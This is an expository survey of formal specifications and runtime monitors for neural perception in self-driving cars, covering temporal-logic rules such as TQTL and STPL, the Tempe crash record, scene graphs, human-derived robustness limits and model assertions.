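# Formal Specifications and Neural-Symbolic Monitoring for Safety-Critical Machine Perception

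## What does a perception system do, and why is it hard to define a correct answer?

A self-driving car, drone or warehouse robot acts on a description of its surroundings that its perception system produces. The system consists of sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and software that turns their raw data into statements such as "a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead". Deep neural networks now do most of this processing. They learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer.

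Engineers of safety-critical software usually begin with a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour that a machine can check. They can try to prove before use that a program meets it. They can also attach a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system against the specification during operation and raises an alarm when it finds a violation. Neural-symbolic monitoring applies runtime monitoring to learned perception by checking a neural network's output against explicit rules, logic or a symbolic model of the scene. Both proof and monitoring require someone to define a correct answer, which is hard to do for perception.

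### One frame, from sensor to planner

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its colour. The lidar adds a cloud of points in three dimensions. On the cars that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the lidar returned up to about 1.39 million points per second, with a usable range of 70 metres, according to the data-labelling company Scale AI. At ten frames a second, that is up to about 139,000 points per frame.

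The first step is detection, in which the network outputs a bounding box for each object it finds. The box is a rectangle around the object in the image, or a cuboid around it in the point cloud. Classification then assigns the object a class from a fixed list (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Networks tend to output several overlapping boxes for one object, so the pipeline described in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) has a clean-up step that discards the lower-scoring ones. The result is a short record of what was detected. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a clip in KITTI, another driving dataset, where object 2 in frame 1, at 0.04 seconds, is a cyclist with probability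 0.57.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that that number is the chance of being right. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with scores between 0.95 and 1.

Tracking then links the boxes in successive frames, so that object 2 in this frame is the same cyclist as object 2 in the last one. It also estimates each object's heading and speed. A prediction step extrapolates each object's path. The planner, which chooses the car's path, receives the resulting list of objects, not the pixels. If a predicted path crosses the car's, the planner slows the car or steers it away.

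The car's movement changes what the camera records next, which changes what the network reports, which in turn changes how the car moves. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, calls this a closed loop and illustrates it with an automatic emergency brake. An error in one frame can therefore alter every later frame. The car also keeps moving during any delay. At 20 metres per second, a car that takes a full second to notice a pedestrian it had missed has already travelled 20 metres.

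### Errors and the conditions of use

Cheng and colleagues list four ways the output for a single frame can be wrong. The system can fail to report a real object (a missed detection), report an object that does not exist (a ghost object), give an object the wrong class, or draw its box too large or too small. All four are mismatches with the ground truth, meaning what is really in the scene.

In a dataset, people supply the ground truth. Human operators at Waymo, the robotaxi company, matched boxes on camera images to boxes in the lidar cloud. Some objects have no match because one sensor's view of them was blocked or did not extend that far. In simulation the ground truth is exact, but it can include objects that real sensors would miss. *Patronus* (2026), a driving system that combines neural and symbolic parts, took its object positions straight from the simulator, including those of pedestrians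 hidden behind parked trucks. Its developers treat the scores as an upper bound on what real sensors would allow. On the road there is no supplied ground truth, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

Developers also state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds, which form its operational design domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a system and the data it encounters in use. Seshia and colleagues point out that many theoretical guarantees about machine learning assume there is no such shift. But a car can stay inside its stated domain and still encounter a scene that its training data barely contained. This is more likely because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, developers often leave part of the domain unwritten and let the collected dataset stand in for it.

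### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the last seconds before the crash step by step.

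The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber had limited testing in the area to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 miles per hour and weather without heavy rain or snow, but had not restricted testing in the dark. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) on a dry, lit road, on a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 350 feet (107 metres). The problem was how the software then classified her and predicted her path. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class (a vehicle in a lane drives along the lane) and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever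 the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and started again from the object's current position.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the left lane |
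| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path |

The planner's list therefore represented a woman walking across the road from left to right as a series of objects that were either standing still or driving along the next lane, and neither prediction crossed the car's path. Even the right label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed velocity, and only while it kept labeling them as pedestrians.

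The planner prepared to steer around a static object 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms, and the car was still moving at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

Perception was only one factor in the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

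After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block. In Uber's re-simulation, the revised system braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The revised system also classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

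### What a frame-by-frame score leaves out

The usual measures of image classification compare the output with the ground truth one frame at a time and average the results. Hekmatnejad and colleagues object that this ignores the relations between frames, which they say mattered in the Tempe crash.

Suppose two networks each classify the same pedestrian in 100 frames and get her class right in 90, so both score 90 per cent. The first makes its ten errors in one unbroken run, while the second makes them in ten isolated frames. Uber's rule would wipe the first network's tracking history twice, once when the run starts and once when it ends, and the second's 20 times.

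In Tempe, a frame-by-frame score would have shown an error, since no frame was labeled "pedestrian". But the score would have been the same if every frame had been wrongly labeled "bicycle", even though that consistent label would have let the tracker accumulate several seconds of sideways movement. The score also measures only the network's output, while the rule that discarded the tracking history was in the software that processed that output.

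To catch this kind of fault, Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose requiring the system to assign a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. This can be checked without ground truth. The Tempe record violates the requirement no later than 3.8 seconds before impact, when the lidar's label changes from "vehicle" back to "other". The car was then a little over 70 metres from the point of collision, and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the limits Uber had set for automated braking. An alarm of this kind would have shown that the labels were unreliable, but not which label was right or that a collision was coming.

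But Uber's software treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her class. A monitor that relied on the same tracking would have recorded a series of short-lived objects, none of which changed class, and would have raised no alarm. It would have needed a separate way to identify these as one object. Other systems also produce unstable labels. In the KITTI clip, an off-the-shelf network labelled the same object a cyclist in frames 0 and 1 and a pedestrian in frame 2.

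### Why no formula over pixels defines a pedestrian

Specifying the right answer directly would be simpler. The standard specification for a program $f$ consists of a pre-condition $P$ on the input and a post-condition $Q$ on the output: $\forall x.\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$. For a sorting program, $P$ requires a list of numbers and $Q$ requires the same numbers in order. For a pedestrian detector, $P$ would have to identify the images that contain pedestrians, and $Q$ would have to require a box around each pedestrian.

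*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains why this attempt fails. Any grid of colour values is an image, but only a tiny share of these grids depict anything, and nobody can describe which ones. Nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, least of all one that covers every camera angle and every kind of weather and light. If somebody did find a formula that extracted the number and location of pedestrians from pixels without error, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and there would be no reason to use the network.

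This argument from circularity does not prove that a specification is impossible. Seshia and colleagues rightly hedge, calling a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible" to write. A rough definition of a pedestrian (upright, two legs, between one and two metres tall) would exclude wheelchair users and might well have excluded a woman whose outline merged with a bicycle's. Even a longer formula could only be tested by asking whether people agree with it image by image, which leads back to labelled data.

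A correct answer is hard to define because of the kind of input a perception system receives, not because the system uses a neural network. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast perception with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs to ACAS Xu are already meaningful quantities, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, and researchers have formally proved safety properties of a neural-network version.

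### What a specification can concern instead

One way out is to specify the whole vehicle. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary if engineers can state precisely what the complete system must do. For the emergency brake, the 2018 survey writes the requirement as

$$G\,[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{obstacle}}) > \Delta]$$

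where $G$ means "at all times" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time. The car must stay more than a distance $\Delta$ from every obstacle while it moves. No pixels appear in the formula, and it also separates the errors that matter from those that do not: confusing a van with a lorry rarely brings the car too close to either.

Distance requirements are hard to monitor in operation because the car measures its distance to an obstacle with its own perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check and raises no alarm. These requirements therefore work best in simulation, which supplies the true distances. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit, uses such requirements to test perception components in closed-loop simulation against a system-level specification.

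A second approach still specifies the network's behavior but does not try to cover all images. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the most common version defines a small region around each training image and requires correct behavior only within those regions.

*CAMUS* states the specification in terms of a simulator's settings. If $g$ is the program that draws an image from a scene description $s$, which lists the pedestrians and their positions, the requirement becomes $\forall s.\ \Phi(s, f(g(s)))$. This means that the network's output must fit the description for every scene the simulator can draw. A pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as one, so the proof applies to real streets only to the extent that the simulator's images match them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) has a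 similar limit, because it replaces the camera, which no equation describes exactly, with a learned model that generates images from the vehicle's state.

The remaining option is to require that the outputs be consistent with one another, as the rule about stable classes does. None of these substitutes defines a pedestrian, but a machine can check each of them, and engineers can place the checker in four locations. A monitor at the network's output can test the reported objects against physical laws and earlier frames. A monitor inside the network can compare the activity of the artificial neurons with the activity that the training data produced. A second channel beside the network can use another sensor or a simpler algorithm to look for obstacles independently and flag any disagreement. A contract at the interface with the controller can state how much perception error the rest of the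 vehicle tolerates, but such contracts give no measure of safety once the perception system breaks them, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025).

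## What can be formally specified about a perception system's output?

A specification for a perception system's object list has to state how the entries may change from one frame to the next. Most researchers write such statements in temporal logic and refer to each object by the identifier the tracker gives it, such as "object 2".

### Temporal operators and the robustness value

A temporal-logic formula starts from predicates, which are basic yes-or-no statements such as "object 2 is a cyclist". Each predicate is true or false in a given frame, and four operators connect the frames:

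- $\bigcirc\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds in the next frame.
- $\Box\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds in this frame and every later one. The emergency-brake requirement above used the letter $G$ for the same operator.
- $\Diamond\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds in this frame or some later one.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds in every frame before it.

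Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so $\Diamond_{[0,1]}\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ holds within one second". Signal temporal logic applies such formulas to measured quantities like speed and distance.

A true-or-false verdict makes no distinction between a car that keeps its distance by ten centimetres and one that keeps it by five metres. Signal temporal logic can return a number instead, the robustness value. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards:

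$$\rho(d>\Delta)=d-\Delta,\qquad \rho(\neg\varphi)=-\rho(\varphi),\qquad \rho(\varphi\wedge\psi)=\min(\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi))$$

The robustness value of an "or" formula is the maximum of the values of its two parts. "Always" takes the minimum over all frames, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Suppose a car must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, and its distances in three frames are 12, 7 and 9 metres. The margins are 7, 2 and 4, so the robustness value of $\Box(d>5)$ is 2. If the second distance were 4 metres, the value would be −1.

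A test program can search for failures by changing a simulated scenario in whatever direction lowers this number. But the minimum records only the worst moment, so a run that comes one metre too close for a single frame gets the same value as a run that stays one metre too close for a hundred frames.

Class labels do not fit this scheme well, because there is no numeric distance between "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Hekmatnejad and colleagues' perception logic returns only true or false, and they leave a meaningful graded version to future work.

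### Timed Quality Temporal Logic

Signal temporal logic works on a fixed set of signals, but the objects in front of a car enter and leave the scene. Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to deal with this. According to *PerceMon* (2021), which presents a monitoring tool, TQTL extends metric temporal logic with ways to reason about perception data.

A TQTL formula can quantify over objects and freeze time. The notation $\forall id_1@x$ takes each object in the current frame in turn and stores that frame in $x$. As the monitor moves to later frames, $t-x$ is the number of seconds since the stored frame, and $n-x$ is the number of frames. The functions $C$ and $P$ look up an object's class and confidence score. $P(id_1)$ still refers to the stored frame, while a variable introduced without the @ refers to the frame the monitor has reached.

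Skysong Innovations, which markets Arizona State University's inventions, gives an example of a rule about confidence: if the system labels an object a cyclist with more than 70 per cent probability, that probability must not fall below 60 per cent in the next five frames. In TQTL this could read

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\Big[\big(C(id_1)=\text{cyclist}\wedge P(id_1)>0.7\big)\Rightarrow \Box\big(n-x\le 5\Rightarrow \forall id_2.(id_2=id_1\Rightarrow P(id_2)\ge 0.6)\big)\Big]$$

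The KITTI clip from the previous section breaks this rule within its first two frames. Object 2 is a cyclist with a score of 0.75 in frame 0 and 0.57 in frame 1, 0.04 seconds later. It is still labeled "cyclist" in frame 1, so the alarm would come before any change of class.

A rule that directly compares two moments must freeze the earlier frame, because otherwise the formula can't refer to the earlier score. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a rule under which an object's score may not drop by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate is too low. The drop is too large if $P(id_2)<0.9\times P(id_1)$, where $P(id_1)$ is the score from the stored frame. Object 2 has a stored score of 0.75, so its limit is $0.9\times 0.75=0.675$, and its later score of 0.57 is below that.

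In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues ran TQTL monitors on the output of YOLO and SqueezeDet, two widely used detection networks. They argue that the results give useful information about quality even without ground-truth labels.

### Worked example: a new object gets a class within one second and keeps it

Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise this requirement as follows, where class 0 means "no class yet":

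$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\big[(C(id_1)=0\Rightarrow A)\wedge(C(id_1)>0\Rightarrow B)\big]$$

$$A=\Diamond\big(t-x\le 1\,\wedge\, n-x\ge 1\,\wedge\,\Box\,\exists id_2.(id_2=id_1\wedge C(id_2)>0)\big)$$

$$B=\Box\,\forall id_3.\big((n-x\ge 1\wedge id_3=id_1)\Rightarrow C(id_3)=C(id_1)\big)$$

Part $A$ requires an object without a class to get one within one second and to have a class in every frame from then on. Part $B$ requires an object that already has a class to keep that same class in every later frame.

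SqueezeDet produced these entries for object 2 in the KITTI clip:

| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

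Every entry has a class, so only part $B$ applies. The monitor stores frame 0, where $C(id_1)$ is "cyclist". In frame 1 it finds object 2 again, and the class matches. In frame 2 the class is "pedestrian", so $C(id_3)=C(id_1)$ is false. One false frame makes the inner "always" false, and one such object makes the "for all" false, so the whole formula is false for the clip.

The two "pedestrian" entries have different causes. In frame 2 the box is about as wide as the cyclist's box in the frames before and after, so the network seems to have relabelled the same object. In frame 4 the box is only 107 pixels wide and nearly coincides with the box of object 3, a pedestrian, in frame 3, so the identifier has probably moved to a different box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that the clip contains tracking errors of this kind. The formula is false in both cases, so its value does not show whether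 the classifier or the tracker was at fault.

Writing requirements in this form is also error-prone. The English sentence allows an object to disappear, as does part $B$, which requires nothing of an absent object. But part $A$ contains $\Box\,\exists id_2$, which requires the object to exist in every later frame. An object that starts without a class, gets one after half a second and then drives out of view therefore satisfies the sentence but violates the formula. Replacing "there exists ... and" with "for all ... implies" would fix this. Hekmatnejad and colleagues concede that their formulas are complex even for experts, and some of the group have built PyFoReL, a simpler language for writing such formulas.

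If the requirement is too strict, they suggest accepting an object that is properly classified in at least four frames out of five. "Properly" would need ground truth. A version without it can require four of the five frames to agree on some class $c$. The logic has no operator for counting, but a formula can list the choices of the one frame $k$ that is allowed to differ:

$$\bigvee_{c}\ \bigvee_{k=0}^{4}\ \bigwedge_{\substack{0\le j\le 4\\ j\neq k}}\bigcirc^{j}\,\exists id_2.\big(id_2=id_1\wedge C(id_2)=c\big)$$

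Here $\bigcirc^{j}$ means "$j$ frames later", and the formula applies to each run of five frames in which the object stays in view. Object 2 has three "cyclist" and two "pedestrian" labels in frames 0 to 4, and again in frames 1 to 5, so it fails the relaxed rule too, by one frame in each run. Correcting the identifier in frame 4 would not help, because that frame has no cyclist box. A three-out-of-five rule would accept the clip. The right threshold depends on how many wrong frames the tracker and planner can tolerate, not on the logic.

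### Regions and Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic

TQTL can compare the coordinates of boxes but cannot treat a box as a region. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combined it with $\mathcal{S}4_u$, an established spatial logic, to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). In STPL, $\sigma(id)$ is the set of points inside an object's box. Formulas can take the intersection $\sqcap$, union $\sqcup$ or complement of such sets, test whether the result is empty, and measure its area. The sets can also be three-dimensional, so a formula can require every 3D box to contain at least one lidar point.

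One STPL rule requires each detected car's box to overlap its own earlier box by at least a tenth of its area over the first three frames after the car appears:

$$Area(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2))\ \ge\ 0.1\times Area(\sigma(id_2))$$

In the KITTI clip, 89 per cent of car 1's box in frame 3 lies inside its box from frame 0. The same overlap test exposes a tracking error with a pedestrian. Object 3 spans pixels 522 to 632 in frame 0 and pixels 877 to 972 in frame 1, so its two boxes do not overlap, and a pedestrian cannot cross a third of the image in the 0.04 seconds between frames.

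Overlap can also replace identifiers when a tracker loses them, as Uber's did in the Tempe crash. A monitor could treat any two overlapping boxes in successive frames as the same object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' version also requires the boxes to have the same class, so it can't detect a change of class. Dropping that condition can cause false alarms. In frame 0 of the KITTI clip, SqueezeDet draws a pedestrian box inside the cyclist's box, probably around the same person. The monitor would match that pedestrian with the cyclist in frame 1 and raise an alarm, although neither box's label had changed.

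### What STPL found in public datasets

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also treated the human-made labels of public datasets as if they were a perception system's output. Under one rule, if a high-confidence object disappears in the next frame and was not near the edge of the image, another object must have hidden it. They used this rule to check the label "largely occluded" in the KITTI tracking benchmark and found inconsistencies in 17 of its 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car had the label but the rule did not support it. In each case, the label one frame earlier was "partly occluded". A violation shows only that the label and the rule disagree, so a person still has to look at the image to decide which is wrong. These inconsistencies matter for any evaluation that treats such labels as ground truth.

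In one nuScenes scene, the camera image shows a car that the labels omit because no lidar point landed on it. One frame later, the labels include it. These two frames violate the rule that an approaching car must have been present, farther away, in the previous frame. This kind of rule can therefore reveal a missed detection without ground truth, but only if the system detects the object in a later frame.

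In the second scene, the labels include a car that another car hides from both the lidar and the cameras. A rule against empty boxes would count this as an error, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that a good tracker may be meant to keep tracking hidden cars. Whether the label is an error depends on which requirement the engineers choose.

### Why the full logic is expensive to monitor

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory. Computer scientists generally believe no polynomial-time method exists for such problems. The difficulty comes from frozen times that depend on each other. If a formula compares three stored frames, a simple monitor has to try every combination, and a 200-frame clip has $200^3$, or eight million.

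Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this with a restricted form called "almost arbitrarily nested", which forbids using a stored time or object inside the scope of another freeze. The monitor can then process each stored frame separately, and the number of steps grows with the square of the clip's length. For three stored frames, this takes $3\times 200^2$, or 120,000, steps. The class-stability formula fits the restricted form because it freezes time only once. The form excludes the rule that an object leaving on the right may only reappear on the right, because checking it requires comparing the object's position in two stored frames and then examining a third.

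Two other things can still slow down monitoring in the restricted form. With up to $S$ objects in a frame and $v$ nested object variables, the monitor may have to try $S^v$ combinations, which is polynomial only if $v$ stays fixed. Repeated unions and intersections of regions can also break a set of boxes into exponentially many pieces. Storing regions on a grid of fixed resolution keeps the work polynomial, but with a large constant factor.

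The running times follow this pattern. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured them on a laptop processor with driving data from Berkeley DeepDrive, with up to 24 objects in a frame:

| Requirement | Object variables | 25 frames (s) | 200 frames (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects stay inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0.132 | 11.31 |
| Boxes never move (compares pairs of frames) | 2 | 1.25 | 63.52 |
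| Boxes never move (compares union and intersection over time) | 1 | 0.006 | 0.176 |
| A vanished object must have been hidden | 3 | 2.23 | 46.88 |

The two rows about boxes that never move express the same requirement in two ways. If a box stays still, the union of all its positions equals their intersection, and a formula that uses this fact ran about 360 times faster than one that compares frames in pairs. The number of objects also affects running time. On 25 artificial frames, the rule about vanished objects took 0.06 seconds with five objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40.

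At 25 frames a second, 200 frames last eight seconds, so the tool could not have checked the slower formulas in real time in a moving car. It is meant for recorded data. *PerceMon* monitors a system while it runs, using formulas that refer only to the past.

### Scene graphs

Boxes and coordinates are awkward for expressing some traffic relations. Whether another car is in the next lane depends on the shape of the road, so checking for a fixed sideways distance gives the wrong answer on a bend. A scene graph represents such relations directly. Its nodes are objects, including lanes and roads, and its edges are named relations such as "is in", "near" or "to the left of".

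Toledo, Woodlief, Elbaum and Dwyer developed a way to monitor driving rules on such graphs. Their Scene Graph Language queries the graph of each frame, and temporal logic connects the answers over time. The group later added symbolic entities, which are names that refer to the same object throughout a sequence of graphs.

*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention to describe a dangerous cut-in by a vehicle $e$. First, $e$ drives in the lane to the car's right, in the same direction and within a set distance. Then it is in the car's own lane, ahead and to the side. Finally, it is directly ahead and too close. Each stage combines predicates on the graph, and temporal operators order the stages. Ramdhan and colleagues used such formulas to search 850 recorded 15-second drives for particular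 scenarios, not to raise alarms.

A formula's verdict can be no more accurate than the graph it is evaluated on. The open-source program used to build graphs from camera images assumes that every road has three lanes and that the car is always in the middle one. It also ignores the direction in which other vehicles are heading. A formula about oncoming traffic would be precise, but the graph would often give its predicates the wrong truth values. Detailed maps and the dataset's position data were used to correct this, and most of the remaining errors were traced to tracking.

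Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, argue that a text-based query language requires expertise and is error-prone, and propose drawing the requirement as a graph instead. An abstract scene graph is a pattern of nodes and edges with conditions on their attributes. In their first example, the car must start braking once it is at most 20 metres from a stationary obstacle. The pattern contains the car and the obstacle, and the conditions require the obstacle's speed to be zero and the car to be within that distance of it. To check a frame, an algorithm searches the actual scene graph for a part with the same structure and then tests the conditions on it.

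Saxena and colleagues call this a research preview and report no measurements. Finding a part of the graph that matches the pattern is NP-complete, so the search time can grow very quickly with the size of the graph, and they say that use during operation will need another method. They also assume that the pattern matches in at most one place, which would not hold on a road with two obstacles. The algorithm returns "false" when it finds no match, so on an empty road it would report that a car had violated the braking rule when it had not. A monitor would need a separate condition to determine when each graph applies.

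### Requirements set by human performance

All of these rules contain numbers that somebody has to choose. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take theirs from experiments on people. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the network's either.

Hu and colleagues measure how much an image has changed using Visual Information Fidelity, an existing estimate of image quality that equals 1 when a changed image is as good as the original. The visual change $\Delta_v$ is 1 minus this value, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. Some photographs were originals, while others had one of eight alterations, such as artificial frost, blur or a change of brightness. For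 each alteration, the researchers estimated the $\Delta_v$ at which human performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy did not drop significantly until $\Delta_v$ reached 0.84, and agreement with the judgement on the original image did not until 0.91.

These limits complete two kinds of requirement. Correctness-preservation states that, within the limit $t_c$, the network $f$ must be at least as accurate on altered images as on originals:

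$$m(f,f^*,P_{t_c})\ \ge\ m(f,f^*,P)$$

Here $m$ is accuracy, $f^*$ is the ground truth, and $P$ and $P_{t_c}$ are the distributions of original and altered images. Prediction-preservation compares the network's label for each altered image with its label for the original, so it does not use $f^*$. It requires the share of matching labels to be as high across all changes within the human limit as it is for barely visible changes. Both properties describe a network's average behaviour over many images, so no single frame can violate them.

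None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but the size of the failures varied greatly. ResNet50, a standard network, classified 99.5 per cent of the original images correctly and 99.1 per cent of those with added noise. Because of the large statistical uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, and a perfect score would have been only half a point higher. Its failure therefore reflects the strictness of the test as much as a weakness in the network. Other failures involved a real loss of accuracy, such as one network's fall from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent on small, low-resolution images with altered contrast.

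The human limits also apply more narrowly than the title suggests, to one question (whether a photograph contains a car), one collection of photographs and one alteration at a time. Hu and colleagues found different limits when they repeated the experiment with another collection. They left out hazards that involve change over time.

### Consistent output can still be wrong

Prediction-preservation and most of the STPL rules compare outputs with each other, so a machine can check them on unlabelled data. Correctness-preservation compares outputs with ground truth, which confines it to labelled datasets and simulation. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* also compares outputs with ground truth. It uses confusion matrices, which count how often the system reports each class for each true class, to calculate the probability that the whole system meets a formal safety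 requirement.

| Requirement | Needs ground truth? | An error it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An object keeps its class | no | the same wrong class in every frame |
| A box overlaps its earlier position | no | a ghost object that moves smoothly |
| A vanished object must have been hidden | no | an object that the system never detected |
| Prediction-preservation | no | the same wrong label before and after the change |
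| Correctness-preservation | yes | errors that the network already makes on the originals |
| Safety probability from a confusion matrix | yes | errors in situations that the labelled data lacks |

Hu and colleagues give an example with three photographs of cars, only one of which ResNet50 recognised as a car. After a slight change in brightness, the network gave the same three labels, so its consistency was 100 per cent although its accuracy was 33 per cent. Under stronger changes, one label switched from one wrong answer to another, so the network failed prediction-preservation. It passed correctness-preservation, which only forbids a drop in accuracy, because its accuracy was still one in three.

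A detector that reports nothing satisfies the class-stability formula in every frame, however many pedestrians are on the road. The formula begins with "for all objects", and empty lists contain no object that could violate it. The rules about confidence, overlap and vanished objects are satisfied for the same reason. Hekmatnejad and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the detector always detects objects. Without that assumption, a monitor needs evidence from outside the list, such as a second sensor, to establish that something is missing from it.

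## How well do rule-based checks catch errors during operation?

Engineers can run most of the rules described above on recorded drives, where a slow check only takes more time and a false alarm only means that someone has to look at an image. In a moving car, the monitor has to finish its check before the car reaches the obstacle, and an alarm may trigger the brakes.

### Model assertions

Programmers have long put assertions into ordinary software, short checks that raise an error when a value is impossible. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a function that takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means no error was detected. Developers write model assertions in Python and don't need temporal logic.

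The main example is flickering. SSD, a detection network trained on still photographs, sometimes finds a car in one video frame, loses it in the next and finds it again in the third. The flicker assertion matches boxes across frames to give each car an identifier, then counts how many times that identifier appears or disappears within a set number of seconds. It permits one change, because cars enter and leave the picture, and fires at two. The function takes 18 lines of code, or 60 with its helper functions. Another assertion projects the lidar's boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no camera box.

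Kang and colleagues measured precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error, by inspecting 50 randomly chosen flagged samples for each assertion by hand. On video from a fixed street camera, the network's output was wrong in 96 per cent of the flicker samples. In the other 4 per cent, the mistake was in the code that matched boxes across frames. The assertion that compared lidar and camera reached 98 per cent, and the lowest figure for any assertion was 88 per cent. With only 50 samples, a result of 96 per cent is compatible with a true precision of about 86 to 99.5 per cent. Precision also doesn't count errors that triggered no assertion.

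A simpler monitor would distrust any detection with a low confidence score. Kang and colleagues showed what it would overlook by ranking the errors that their assertions found in the street video. Some had higher scores than 94 per cent of all the boxes. (A car that flickers out has no box and so no score, so they used the average score from the surrounding frames.)

The flagged frames also served as training data. When a car vanishes for one frame, its boxes in the neighbouring frames show roughly where the missing box belongs. Kang and colleagues filled in such boxes automatically and retrained SSD on 750 flickering frames and 250 random ones, with no human labelling. SSD's mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Some of that gain may have come from training on video of the same street, which was not in SSD's original training data. The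 difference was smaller when every method used properly labelled frames from that street. After five rounds, choosing frames by assertion scored 1.5 points higher than choosing them at random, though it needed 40 per cent fewer labels to reach a score of 62.

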